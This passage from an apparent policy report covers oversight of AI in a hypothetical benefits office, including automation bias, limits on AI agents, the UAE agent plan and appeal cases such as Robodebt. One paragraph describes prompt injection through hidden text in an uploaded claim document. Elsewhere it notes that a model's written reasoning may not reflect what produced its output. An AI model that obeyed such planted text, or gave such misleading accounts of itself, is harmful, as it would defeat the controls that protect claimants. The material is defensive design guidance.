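The 60% figure is an assumption, and a real office would need to measure its own reviewers and then try to improve on the result.

One way to improve human review is to have reviewers make their own judgment before they see the system's output. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, used this order in an experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, and 702 members of the public. Participants identified a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Recording the first answer let the researchers see when someone abandoned a correct answer after receiving advice. The cadets were less prone to automation bias than the public. Their training covers AI, but Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove the training made the difference. The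 cadets were future officers answering a survey, so the experiment doesn't show how serving officials behave under pressure.

In the benefits office, a reviewer could first record whether the file shows undeclared income and which document proves it. The screen would show the score and the system's reasons only after that, because the reasons can mislead the reviewer. EDPS cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants with the help of a machine's recommendations. The clinicians chose significantly less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation.

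Judging first has a weakness here, because a reviewer who receives only flagged files knows that the system suspects every claimant. The office could hide this by adding an equal number of unflagged files, but it would then need 26 reviewers instead of 13. Testing a sample would take less work. If the office mixed 2,000 flagged files with 2,000 unflagged ones and didn't tell reviewers which were which, the extra files would take about 670 hours, less than half of one reviewer's year. The office could then compare the verdicts on those flagged files with verdicts in the ordinary queue to see how much the flag alone influences reviewers.

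The office can plant errors to measure how many its reviewers catch. It takes closed claims that investigators have confirmed as honest, falsely flags each one as fraud and puts them in the review queue, without sending letters to the claimants. Reviewers should know that there are test files, but not which ones they are, because staff who discover a secret test will reasonably resent it. The office should also plant confirmed frauds, because otherwise a reviewer could get a perfect result by clearing everything.

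If each of the 13 reviewers gets 50 falsely flagged files a year, the test takes about 1% of their time. The 650 files together give a fairly precise result for the whole team. If the team really clears 60% of falsely flagged files, the measured rate will usually fall between 56% and 64%. For one reviewer with the same true rate and only 50 files, the range is about 46% to 74%, which is too wide to justify a bonus or a reprimand. The office should use the test to judge its procedure and staffing, not to rank reviewers.

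Planted errors also help with a legal difficulty. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that automation bias is hard to prove because, for many decisions, the unbiased outcome is unknown. The office knows the right answer for a file it planted. Planted errors become more useful as the system improves. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people made more automation-bias errors with a constantly accurate tool than with one whose accuracy varied. A reviewer who meets one wrong flag in a hundred may stop looking for them, and planted errors give her more to find.

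The office should also record every decision to uphold or clear a flag, with the reviewer's reason, and break these records down by group. Kentucky's judges show why a total isn't enough, since an office could have a reasonable override rate even if most of its overrides favoured one group. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's account of the experiment with professionals, recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. The professionals complained that they never learned whether their decisions, or the AI's, had been right. Reviewers in the benefits office should therefore learn what the investigators found, and investigators should check a sample of cleared flags as well as the upheld ones.

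Officials also need guidance on when to disagree with the model. The office could list the kinds of facts the model doesn't have, such as an employer's letter explaining a late payment or a hospital stay that explains a missed appointment. It could also list details that seem suspicious but turned out to predict nothing, such as the out-of-state addresses.

Finally, disagreeing with the system must not be harder or riskier for an official than agreeing with it. If she can uphold a flag with one click but has to write a memo and find a manager to clear one, she will be tempted to uphold it. The child welfare screeners overruled their system despite a similar obstacle, but the office can remove the obstacle by asking for the same short reason either way. The EDPS notes that people hesitate to override a system in case it later proves right. An official who clears a claim in good faith and turns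 out to be wrong shouldn't face discipline for that alone, especially if nobody is disciplined for refusing honest claimants.

The office should not set a target for the number of refusals. A manager who tells staff to stop overriding the system, as some did in Poland, should have to put the instruction in writing and send it to the director. Reviewers who keep clearing the same kind of flag should also be able to report the pattern to the director, who should then have to either suspend those flags or explain in writing why they will continue.

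## Setting limits for AI agents that act for the state

A fraud-detection system stops once it has raised a flag, so a reviewer can clear the flag if it is wrong. An AI agent, by contrast, plans and takes several steps towards a goal, using other software, without a person directing each step.

Suppose the benefits office tells an agent to complete new claims. The agent finds that one claim lacks a payslip, writes to the claimant, waits 14 days, gets no reply, marks the claim incomplete and closes it. The claimant was in hospital and never saw the letter. She loses the benefit, although no official refused her claim. A rule that officials must approve every refusal wouldn't have helped her, because the agent's record contains no refusal.

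The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* uses the example of scheduling a meeting to explain how much freedom an agent can have. At the lowest level, the software suggests times and a person sends the invitations. At the second, it drafts an invitation for approval. At the third, it books the meeting after a general instruction and tells the user afterwards. At the highest, it monitors people's calendars and moves the meeting when their calendars change. In a benefits office, an agent at the highest level would monitor payroll records and change people's payments.

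### The United Arab Emirates' plan

In April 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced a plan to move half of the federal government's sectors, services and operations to AI agents within two years, "for autonomous execution and decision-making". Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* quotes him as saying that AI can already run a series of actions "without human intervention". He added that the government would assess ministers partly on how fast they adopted the new approach.

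In May the UAE Cabinet approved moving the first federal services, which serve the public and businesses, to AI agents. It also approved training for 80,000 federal employees and put each minister in charge of a team to carry out the change, according to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*. In August more than 100 federal officials attended a workshop that started the project's policy and strategy work. Its core principle was "human leads, AI enables", and it covered how to classify tasks, according to Asianet Newsable's *UAE launches agentic AI project to transform 50% of govt operations*.

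These figures were still targets in late November, when the Cabinet approved a full strategy and a shared technical platform called FedAI. State news agency WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026) reports that the government also wants to halve the time its operations take and improve the "quality and accuracy" of its outputs by 90%, but doesn't explain how anyone would measure that improvement. Mira, an assistant for people who use government services, is due in March 2027. It will focus first on work permits, passports, health care and education, according to The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026).

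Some agents are already in use. WAM's *UAE harnesses AI to deliver proactive, autonomous government services* (2026) describes a platform in Abu Dhabi that renews certain licences before they expire, without an application. Ajman announced in July that an agent had renewed a trade licence. Dubai's electricity and water authority counts 16 of its 21 services as transformed, although 13 of those rely on a single framework for reconciling payments. These examples come from the governments of individual emirates, while the 50% target applies to the federal government.

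It may also be hard to tell whether the government has met the target. Gulf News' *UAE targets 50% of government services and operations* reports that a self-assessment will help determine which systems count as agentic, and ministers who are judged on adoption have a reason to count borderline systems. In April the aim was for agents to make decisions autonomously, but by November it was for them to "support" half of operations, which a ministry could achieve while its officials still made every decision.

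Ramos, a former UNESCO official, and Stojmenova Duh, a former Slovenian digital minister, called the plan "reckless" in a Project Syndicate commentary. They object that an agent's mistake can affect thousands of people before anyone notices, that the cause is hard to trace when each step builds on the last, and that citizens have to prove their innocence. They cite the Dutch and Australian benefit scandals, as well as home care in Arkansas and Idaho, where algorithms replaced nurses' assessments and some disabled people lost 20–50% of their care overnight.

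Those cases support the points about scale and the burden of proof, but they mostly involved systems that scored people or calculated amounts. They are weaker evidence about agents, where the difficulty of tracing a cause through many steps matters most.

The government says that people will get services faster and spend less time on paperwork, and that human oversight will remain where required. Its best example is the automatic renewal of licences, which gives people something they are entitled to and might have forgotten to request. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh give the examples of frozen benefits and refused residency permits. A government could reasonably let agents renew licences but forbid them to freeze benefits or refuse permits. The April and May announcements don't specify which decisions officials must still make.

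The UAE is a federation of hereditary monarchies, and its citizens can't vote the government out. Ministers answer to the rulers, who assess their performance. The plan therefore can't show whether agents are compatible with democratic control. A democracy that copied the plan would also copy the incentive to hand decisions to agents quickly, and its ministers would have to defend the results to voters.

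### Official guidance for agencies

Officials from several governments formed a working group on AI agents at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies. In the OECD paper *Governing with agentic AI*, published in September 2026, the group's members agree that agents could bring real value but that the technology is developing faster than the safeguards it needs. This is their own view, not the OECD's official position. The group is still working out what good practice looks like, so agencies that need rules now have to use national guidance.

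In January 2026, Singapore's infocomm and media regulator, IMDA, published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* for organisations in general. The framework says that humans must remain accountable, but that watching every agent continuously is "impractical at scale". Singapore's public agencies also have their own technology manual, which the government hasn't fully published, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026).

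The regulator is right about scale. If each of the benefits office's million claims took 20 steps, and an official needed 30 seconds to approve each step, the office would need about 111 officials just for approvals. They would also approve steps so quickly that few would notice a mistake.

In its guidance for government, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) expects agencies that use AI agents to apply its *Agentic AI addendum to the AI technical standard for Australian Government*. The DTA describes three kinds of oversight. An official can approve an action in advance, watch the agent in real time with the power to intervene, or audit a sample of actions afterwards. The DTA gives payments, entitlements and mass notifications as examples of actions that need approval in advance.

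### How small errors add up

An agency can't choose between these kinds of oversight sensibly without knowing how often its agent goes wrong over a whole case. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99.5% of the time, and a claim takes 20 steps. If the errors are independent, meaning that a mistake at one step makes a mistake at another no more or less likely, the chance of completing a claim without any error is

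0.995²⁰ ≈ 0.905.

About 9.5% of claims therefore contain at least one error, which for the benefits office is about 95,000 claims a year. To reduce that share to 1%, the agent would have to get each step right about 99.95% of the time, making a tenth as many mistakes.

Some errors, such as a misspelt note in the file, are harmless, but others cause further errors in later steps. An agent that mistakes a weekly wage for a monthly one at step 3 may calculate the wrong benefit at step 8 and pay it at step 15. The DTA warns that such cascades are more likely without clear decision points and approvals.

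Errors are also unlikely to be independent. Suppose 95% of files are simple and the agent never gets them wrong. The other 5% are messy, perhaps because the claimant has three employers or a foreign payslip, and the agent fails at 10% of the steps in them. Its average reliability is still 99.5% per step, but now only about 4,400 claims in 100,000 contain an error, because the errors are concentrated in the messy files. About 88% of claimants with messy files have an error in their claim. The office could avoid most of these errors by sending messy files to officials, provided it had measured which files the errors occurred in.

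A shared fault can also affect many claims at once. The office handles about 4,000 claims per working day. If an update breaks a step that every claim goes through, all 4,000 can go wrong in a day, and last year's error rate would not have predicted it.

If a built-in check after every step catches and corrects 80% of mistakes, the error rate per step falls from 0.5% to 0.1%, and about 2,000 claims in 100,000 still contain an error. A single check at the end that caught 80% of faulty claims would leave a similar number, 1,900. But by then the agent may have sent the letter and stopped the payment, so the office should check before any step that affects the claimant.

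These figures depend on the check working as well on the files the agent gets wrong as on the rest. If a model misreads a foreign payslip and then checks its own reading, it will probably misread it again. Comparing the wage with tax records is a better check because the information comes from a separate source.

### A mandate the agent can't exceed

Before an agent starts work, the agency should write down the agent's purpose, the legal power it uses, what it may do and what it must leave to officials. In the benefits office, this mandate could let the agent request documents and, if the law allows, calculate and pay fixed entitlements. It would bar the agent from refusing, cutting or reclaiming a benefit, imposing a penalty, or closing a claim because a document is missing. The last restriction would have protected the claimant in hospital.

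A mandate has no effect if the agent can act outside it, so the agency also has to limit the agent's permissions. An agent that only drafts letters needs to read files and save drafts, so it shouldn't have a password that also lets it change bank details. The Government of Canada recommends read-only access by default, with permission to act added only for the steps that need it. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes turning the mandate into a digital credential, so that other systems would reject any action it doesn't cover.

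In one of the Canadian guide's case studies, an agent was supposed only to draft replies to the public. But the ticketing system automatically marked cases as resolved after certain replies, so the agent closed cases that nobody had finished. The guide's safer design prevents the agent from sending replies or changing a case's status, and pauses it if it tries. A list of permissions wouldn't have revealed the problem, so an agency needs to test what each permission does in the connected systems.

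Narrow permissions also limit the damage if somebody manipulates the agent. A claimant could upload a document with hidden text telling the agent to approve the claim, which is called prompt injection. Developers can tell an agent to ignore such instructions, but it may sometimes follow them anyway. If the agent has no permission to approve claims, the hidden text can't get the claim approved this way. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) offers a method for setting these limits. It lists what an agent can do, such as run code or modify files, identifies the risks of each ability and matches them with technical controls.

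### A named official, and limits on money and cases

Every agent needs a named official responsible for it. The DTA wants agencies to make a human accountable even when an agent makes decisions by itself across several steps. Canada's guide adds that when the responsible person leaves the job, the agency should pause or shut down the agent unless someone else has explicitly taken responsibility for it.

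The official named as responsible for an agent cannot review a million claims herself. She can fairly be held responsible for the agent's mandate, its limits and the response to warnings, but only if she can tighten the limits and stop the agent without asking permission. Without those powers, she is just someone to blame. The minister remains responsible for the decision to use an agent at all.

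Limits on how much money an agent can pay out and how many cases it can process reduce the damage it can do before an official notices. A benefits office might cap automatic payments at €2,000 per claimant per month. A cap on each payment would be weaker, because an agent might split a €3,000 payment in two to complete it. The office could also let the agent process 500 claims at a time and release the next batch only after officials had checked 25 of them. A fault that affected every claim could then be caught after reaching 500 people instead of 4,000.

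Checking 25 files per batch would take about 11 officials if each file took 20 minutes. These checks would detect a fault affecting one claim in ten about 93% of the time, but a fault affecting one in a hundred only about 23%. To catch rare errors, the office would also have to combine results from many batches and look for patterns in complaints.

New agents should start with lower limits. Singapore's government technology agency introduced coding agents in phases to monitor the risks as their use grew, according to Rajah & Tann's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies*. Coding is easier to test than benefit decisions, but the same principle applies. The office could begin with simple claims in one town and raise the limits after measuring the errors.

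### Actions that always need approval

The Government of Canada recommends human confirmation whenever an agent changes something in another system, for instance by sending, approving, spending or updating, unless the likely impact is low and the action is trivially reversible. This recommendation covers more actions than the DTA's examples. If the benefits office followed it strictly, officials would have to confirm every routine payment. Confirming a million payments at two minutes each would take about 22 officials.

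The office could defend letting the agent make fixed payments within the cap, with sample checks, because the law leaves no discretion and the office can correct most mistakes. It should require an official to approve any action that takes money away from a claimant or ends her claim, however that action is labelled in the software. An official should also have to approve any letter the agent sends to thousands of people, since one wrong sentence about a deadline could make many of them miss it.

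When a task needs approval, the agent must be unable to finish it until an official approves. If it can finish while the request waits in someone's inbox, the approval is only advisory. The DTA wants agencies to build approvals into the system's logic so that agents can't bypass them. Like reviewers of fraud flags, the official who approves also needs the time and information to disagree.

### Logs that reconstruct a decision

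Good logs are the best available answer to Ramos and Stojmenova Duh's worry about losing track of causes. For each step, the office should record the time, the agent's identity and version, the information it used, the action it took, the result and any human approval. The Canadian guide recommends keeping these records in a system the agent can't change.

Detailed logs can put privacy at risk. The guide advises agencies to record the type of information an agent passes to other software, and to keep the actual values only when oversight, security or the integrity of the programme requires them. Oversight of a benefit decision requires them, because a log that records only that the agent used a wage figure can't show that the figure was wrong. The office should keep the figure and restrict who can see it.

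The DTA also suggests recording a model's step-by-step reasoning. This can help officials spot a misunderstanding, but a model can write a plausible explanation that doesn't match what produced its output. The record of inputs and actions is more reliable evidence. The office could test its logs each month by asking an official to reconstruct the outcomes of 20 closed cases she hadn't worked on. If she can't find the wage that led to a payment, a court probably couldn't either.

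Reconstructing a decision is harder when several agencies use agents. If the tax office's agent sends a wrong income figure to the benefits agent, the benefits official can see the figure but not how it was produced. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes registering agents under a recorded agreement between the organisations, so that it stays clear who is responsible. The two offices would also need a shared case number in their logs.

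### Stopping the agent and undoing its work

A stop button should be outside the agent, so that it still works if the agent malfunctions. The office should test it during normal working hours and time how long the agent takes to stop. An agent that handles 4,000 claims in an eight-hour day processes 500 an hour, so if it takes 30 minutes to stop, it will process another 250.

The office also has to decide what happens to work in progress when it stops the agent. If stopping the agent stops all payments, officials will hesitate to do it, and claimants will suffer when they do. A better design would immediately block new cuts and closures but continue existing payments at the last amount that an official or an earlier check had confirmed.

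The office then has to undo the mistakes. The DTA recommends automatic rollback, which returns a system to an earlier state, as one way to recover from failures. This works well for a database but can be dangerous for benefits. If the agent has overpaid 3,000 people by €200 each, an automatic reversal would take €600,000 from their bank accounts or future payments. Reclaiming money is an adverse decision even when the original payment was a mistake, so an official should decide whether to recover it and how quickly.

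After reopening the file of the claimant in hospital, the office has to pay what it owes her and correct its records, then use the log to find every other office that received notice of the closure. If the housing department cut her rent support because of that notice, it has to reverse that decision too. Canada's guide recommends a legal review of cases where a full reversal is impossible, to identify those where an agency shouldn't use an AI agent at all. Closing her claim is one of those cases if she could lose her flat before anyone noticed the mistake.

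## Giving reasons, and letting people challenge a decision

The claimant who came home from hospital to find her claim closed gets her benefit back only if someone reopens the file. Usually she has to ask for that herself, so the office's careful logs don't help her much until she has found out what happened and told an official it was wrong.

To challenge the decision, she has to know that a system was involved, why it affected her, and what data it used. She also needs a person to talk to, and an income while the office reviews her case. The reviewer must be free to reach a different decision. If the same fault affected other people, the office should correct their cases too.

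### Telling people that a system was involved

The benefits office should write to a claimant about a fraud flag before it decides anything, while a mistake is still easy to correct. The letter would say that software picked out her claim for checking, that an official will decide, and how she can reply. Caputo distinguishes understanding a decision from knowing which official or institution is responsible for it. A claimant needs both, so the letter should also name the team responsible for the decision.

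The public also needs notice when an agency changes its method. Until the end of 2015, nurses in Arkansas assessed how many hours of home care a disabled person should get under Medicaid, the American public health scheme for people on low incomes. In January 2016 the state began to allocate the hours with a formula, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*. Seven people sued a year later, saying the change had cut their hours by 43% on average, as Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)* reports. Within two weeks a judge barred the department from cutting their hours. The state's Supreme Court upheld that order and held that the seven didn't have to go through the department's own appeals before suing.

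In May 2018 the trial court found that the department's public notice of the new rule hadn't described the nature and significance of the change. The court barred the formula for everyone in the state until the department adopted it properly. The department couldn't go back to relying on its nurses' judgment, because the federal agency that oversees Medicaid said it would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion", according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*. The department issued an emergency rule, and the trial court held the department in contempt. In April 2019 the Arkansas Supreme Court reversed the contempt finding, as Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019) reports. By then the department had made a new rule and the trial court had lifted its ban, according to the Supreme Court of Arkansas'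 *Dept. of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019).

Seven people won a ruling that temporarily protected everyone in the programme. But they won because the notice was defective, and an agency can fix that by issuing a better one. The ruling didn't require the department to show that its formula measured anybody's needs correctly.

### What counts as a reason

Suppose the benefits office refuses a claim, and its letter contains these four sentences.

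| Sentence in the letter | What it is | What the claimant can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| "This benefit ends when income exceeds €1,200 a month." | The rule applied | Argue that an exception covers her |
| "A payroll record shows that you earned €1,450 in March." | A fact found | Show that the record belongs to someone else |
| "Your income varies more than most claimants' income." | A factor that moved her score | Very little, because it is true |
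| "Your claim was inconsistent with the information we hold." | Possibly text written afterwards | Ask which information |

The rule and the payroll record together give the office a reason to refuse the claim. If the claimant proves that the record belongs to another woman with the same name, the office no longer has a reason to refuse it. Her varying income explains why the claim was flagged, but it doesn't justify a refusal, since it breaks no rule.

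When an official asks a language model to write up a refusal, the reasons in the text may not match what produced the decision, just as an AI agent's account of its own reasoning may not. The office can test each stated reason by asking whether the decision would change if that statement turned out to be false. If the decision would stay the same, the statement isn't the reason for it. The safest procedure is for the official to record the rule and the fact behind the decision first, and then use the software only to put them into plain language.

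A notice can be truthful and still not give the reason for a decision. Idaho's Department of Health and Welfare sent disabled people notices that their Medicaid budgets had changed. According to the ACLU of Idaho's *Injunction will restore over $16 million in assistance to adults*, Judge B. Lynn Winmill found that the notice said only that "several factors may have affected their individual budget", without explaining which factors had affected whom. This was the third time in just over two years that a federal court had rejected the department's defense of its notices.

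### Dun & Bradstreet Austria and the secret formula

The EU's Court of Justice has since ruled on how much a person may learn about an automated decision. A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet. Her score was actually good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). An Austrian court held that the agency had broken the GDPR by not giving her "meaningful information about the logic involved". She still got no explanation, because the court that had to enforce the judgment didn't know what information the agency had to give her. That court referred the question to the Court of Justice.

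In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union answered in case C-203/22 that the agency has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. According to the Court's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), it may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Sending her only the algorithm isn't enough, because a page of formulas is neither concise nor intelligible.

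In the benefits office, such an explanation might say that the system would not have flagged the claim if the claimant's monthly income had varied by less than 30%. She could reply that she picks fruit in summer and has always declared the income. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) reviews research on this type of explanation, much of which looks for changes that a person can realistically make. That suits someone who wants a loan next year, but a benefit claimant has a different need, since the office shouldn't tell her to earn steadier wages. If the system would have cleared her had she been born in another country, she can't change where she was born, but her lawyer can use the explanation to challenge the decision.

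The office can also be selective about which of these explanations it gives. When a model uses 20 pieces of information, several such explanations may be true of the same flag. The office could mention her irregular income and leave out that a different postcode would also have cleared her. A reviewer should therefore see every factor that could have changed the result by itself, even if the letter mentions only the main ones.

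The court ruled that national law can't rule out access to an explanation whenever a trade secret is at stake. *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, from datenschutz notizen, reports that this affected a provision of Austria's data protection act. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret must instead give the information to a regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see. This procedure is a workable answer to suppliers who keep their methods secret, but it does little for people without the patience of this customer, who went to a regulator and several courts over €10 a month.

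### Idaho, where claimants couldn't use the evidence

Letting a judge see the secret may not be enough when only the claimant can spot the mistake. Idaho gives adults with developmental disabilities a yearly Medicaid budget for care at home. An assessor ticked boxes about needs such as eating and washing, and software used the answers to calculate the budget. One woman's calculation started at $24,476.75. The software subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, among other adjustments. According to Courthouse News, the people who sued said the starting figure had once been $54,965.

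In 2016 the federal court held that the tool was so unreliable that it violated due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure. The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) describes how the state started with 3,512 records but built the tool from 733. One record had shown a budget of $24 million. The state never checked how many people got too little, though a manager estimated that about 15% might need more. Officials used to reconsider the tool's figures, and they raised 62% of the budgets they looked at, but the state abolished that step. People who ask for reconsideration probably have better grounds than most, so 62% isn't the error rate for everyone.

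The appeals that remained were very hard to use. A manager could raise a budget only for "health and safety", a phrase that no regulation defined, and the department didn't explain its refusals. Almost 39% of participants had no legal guardian, and nobody was paid specifically to help them appeal. The manager answered "I'm not aware that we do anything" when a lawyer asked what the department did for someone with no family, advocate or volunteer.

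People also couldn't use the assessor's scoring booklet at a hearing, because its publisher feared that copies would spread. A few points on the score could change a person's budget by thousands of dollars. A woman's sister would know if the assessor had overestimated how well the woman could cook for herself, which a judge reading the booklet alone wouldn't know. The court said that a protective order and access to only the relevant pages would address most of the publisher's concern.

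The court required the state to define "health and safety" in writing, give reasons when it rejected a review, let people use the scoring pages in appeals, and plan regular tests of the tool. Before confirming a cut to anyone's benefits, the state also had to find a competent person who would commit to helping them appeal. The Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit* says that Medicaid will pay and train people to help with appeals, which is a stronger right than permission to bring a friend.

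The state agreed in a settlement to replace the tool, then chose another commercial assessment whose publisher wouldn't release the manual. A federal magistrate judge ruled that keeping the manual from people throughout the process, especially on appeal, "defies logic", according to the ACLU of Idaho, whose lawyers represent the claimants. The publisher then stopped working with Idaho, and the state had to start again. The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2025) held the department in civil contempt for missing a June 2022 deadline, though the judge found it a close call whether the department had done enough to avoid contempt. In November 2025, more than nine years after the 2016 ruling, the state still had no fair replacement, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*. Before signing a contract, an agency should ask the supplier whether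 claimants may see the scoring rules, because it may lose the whole system if they can't.

### An income during the review, and a reviewer who can say yes

The Idaho claimants could keep up a long legal challenge partly because a court had restored their budgets to pre-cut levels. Without that, many would probably have had to accept whatever the department offered.

Paying people during a review costs money because some of them are cheating. Suppose the benefits office pays €600 a month and a review takes two months. Fraudulent claimants may appeal more readily than honest ones because an appeal keeps the payments coming. If 15% of the 9,000 fraudulent claimants it refused appeal, the office pays them €1.62 million during their reviews. If 5% of the 19,800 honest claimants it wrongly refused appeal, it pays those 990 people €1.19 million, which it owed them anyway. The office can try to recover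 the €1.62 million later, but it can't give back a flat that an honest claimant lost while waiting without payments. The best way to reduce the cost is to review faster, since a one-month review would cost half as much.

Many disputes can be settled in a conversation. A claimant may clear up a mistaken payroll record in a ten-minute phone call, but only if the official who answers can correct the record and not just read out the decision letter.

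A formal reviewer needs the power to change a decision. In Idaho, a hearing officer could uphold a decision on someone's care plan or send it back to the official who made it, but couldn't change the budget or approve services the official had rejected. A person could therefore win the hearing and get the same answer again. The benefits office should assign each review to someone who took no part in the refusal and who can hear new evidence and grant the claim. The reviewer should also require the office to prove the facts it relied on, rather than making the claimant disprove them.

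### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme got that last point backwards nationwide. It used simple automation and no AI. The computer only matched records and did a division.

The benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office held yearly totals. When better information was missing, the scheme divided the yearly total by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight. A student might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose her job and claim benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income while she claimed. The scheme would spread her A$26,000 across the whole year, giving her an income of A$1,000 in each fortnight, and so calculate that she had been overpaid and owed the government money.

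The legal test was what she had earned in a particular fortnight, which an average can't show. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commision Overview of Final Report* (2024) reports the official inquiry's finding that the scheme produced inaccurate results and didn't comply with the income rules in the Social Security Act.

Normally an agency that claims a debt has to prove it. Under Robodebt, people had to prove that they owed nothing, if necessary with payslips from jobs they had left years before. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh point out that this is hardest on people who lack time, money, language skills or a lawyer. Some couldn't answer the letters at all because of disability or distress, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Markers on vulnerable people's files should have kept them out of the scheme or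 got them extra help, but staff applied these inconsistently, and the markers often lapsed.

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh put the number of people at 433,000, which would average about A$4,000 each. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000 victims, which may be a wider count.

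People did appeal, and many won. Community Legal Centres Australia reports numerous rulings against averaging by the first tier of the appeals tribunal, the AAT. Each ruling cancelled or changed only one person's debt, and the scheme went on. The recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) suggest that the benefits agency had little reason to stop because it could lose individual cases quietly. The Commission told the agency to set up a system to alert senior officials to rulings that raised important legal questions. It also wanted the tribunal's successor to publish its important first-instance rulings on social security, so that other claimants and their lawyers could use them.

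The government stopped using averaging alone in November 2019, almost three years after heavy public criticism began. In 2020 it settled a class action and reduced every debt based wholly or partly on averaging to zero.

The Commission made 57 recommendations, including pausing debt recovery while someone disputes the debt, unless the law expressly allows recovery to continue, and giving vulnerable people more face-to-face help. For automated decisions, it wanted a clear route to review, plain-language notice on departments' websites, and published rules that independent experts could check. Parliament has since enacted some of the recommendations. The Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the AAT in October 2024, and the act that created it requires the tribunal to publish decisions with significant conclusions of law. The act also revived the Administrative Review Council, which oversees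 the whole review system. By the end of 2024, the government had only reached the stage of public consultation on a general law for automated decisions.

### What appeals leave uncorrected

Even a good appeals system helps only the people who appeal. Each year, after its reviewers have cleared most of the false flags, the benefits office still wrongly refuses 19,800 honest claimants. If 5% of them (990 people) appeal and 90% of those win, the office corrects 891 decisions and leaves 18,909 wrong.

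Making appeals fairer barely changes this. If all 990 people who appealed won, 18,810 others would still have lost money that the law gives them. Doubling the share who appeal helps more, but 18,018 people would still lose that money. Appeals would correct half of the wrong refusals only if about 56% of these claimants appealed. AI tools that write appeals may lead more people to appeal, but probably not those who never opened the letter.

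The appeal figures can also mislead the office about its own performance. If only honest people win appeals, the office reverses 891 of its 28,800 refusals a year, or 3%. A director could truthfully tell parliament that 97% of refusals had stood, even though 69% of all refusals were wrong. The success rate among honest people who appealed, nine in ten, is more revealing.

### Correcting cases that nobody appealed

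To estimate how many of its other refusals are wrong, the office could review 300 chosen at random from those that nobody had appealed. At an hour each, the review would take a fifth of one official's working year, so it would cost very little. It would find about 200 wrong refusals, assuming that no frauds had appealed. That would be enough reason for the director to act without waiting for more appeals.

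Reopening all 27,909 refusals that appeals had not reversed would take about 19 officials a full year. At €60,000 per official, this would cost about €1.1 million, or about €60 for each person whose case the office corrects. If a successful appeal exposes a specific fault, such as the system reading a weekly wage as a monthly one, the office can search its logs for the same fault and reopen far fewer files.

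The back payments are the expensive part. If each of the 18,909 people is owed six months of benefit at €600 a month, the bill is about €68 million. The treasury saves that money when people don't appeal, so the choice to reopen cases shouldn't depend on whether the treasury thinks it can afford to. The office could commit in advance to reopening every similar case if a sample shows that more than, say, 10% of refusals are wrong. The main argument against this is that people and agencies should be able to rely on closed cases staying closed. That is a good reason not to reopen payments that people have already spent, but a weak one for keeping a refusal that the office knows is wrong. Since the office would reopen only refusals, nobody would lose a benefit.

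Money won't repair every harm. Ji uses the term "counterfactual reparation" for acknowledging and repairing the loss of options people had before an AI-guided decision went wrong. For a claimant who lost her flat, that could mean priority for another one and a letter that clears her name with the landlord. The office should offer this before she asks, because it already has her address and a record of what it did.

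Australia cancelled the debts in 2020, which shows that an agency can correct cases in bulk, including those of people who never appealed. The agency needed only a list of the debts it had raised using averaging, and it could have started on that list at the end of 2016.

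## Giving citizens a say in how AI is used

A claimant can appeal to get a refusal corrected, but the appeal doesn't change the threshold that got them flagged, and it comes too late to affect the office's decision to buy the AI system.

Citizens can have a say in whether a government adopts a system, in its aims and thresholds, and in judging how well it works once it is running. In the benefits office, the choice to adopt is open until the director signs the contract, after which cancelling costs money. Thresholds stay open much longer because the minister can change them in an afternoon. The best times to consult people about them are before she first sets them and whenever an update changes who gets flagged. Reports about how the system works can start only after launch, and they can change something only if the office has committed to acting on them, for example by suspending the flag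 when an error rate gets too high.

These reports can be useful even if the people who send them are unrepresentative. Each year the system wrongly flags 22,770 honest claimants with irregular earnings. If 1% of them write in, the office gets about 230 letters from fruit pickers, supply teachers and taxi drivers. Nobody could calculate an error rate from those letters, but anyone who read them would see that the system wrongly flags people whose earnings vary. One purpose of a public register is to tell people which systems the office uses, so that more of them can report problems.

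### Consultations and citizens' assemblies

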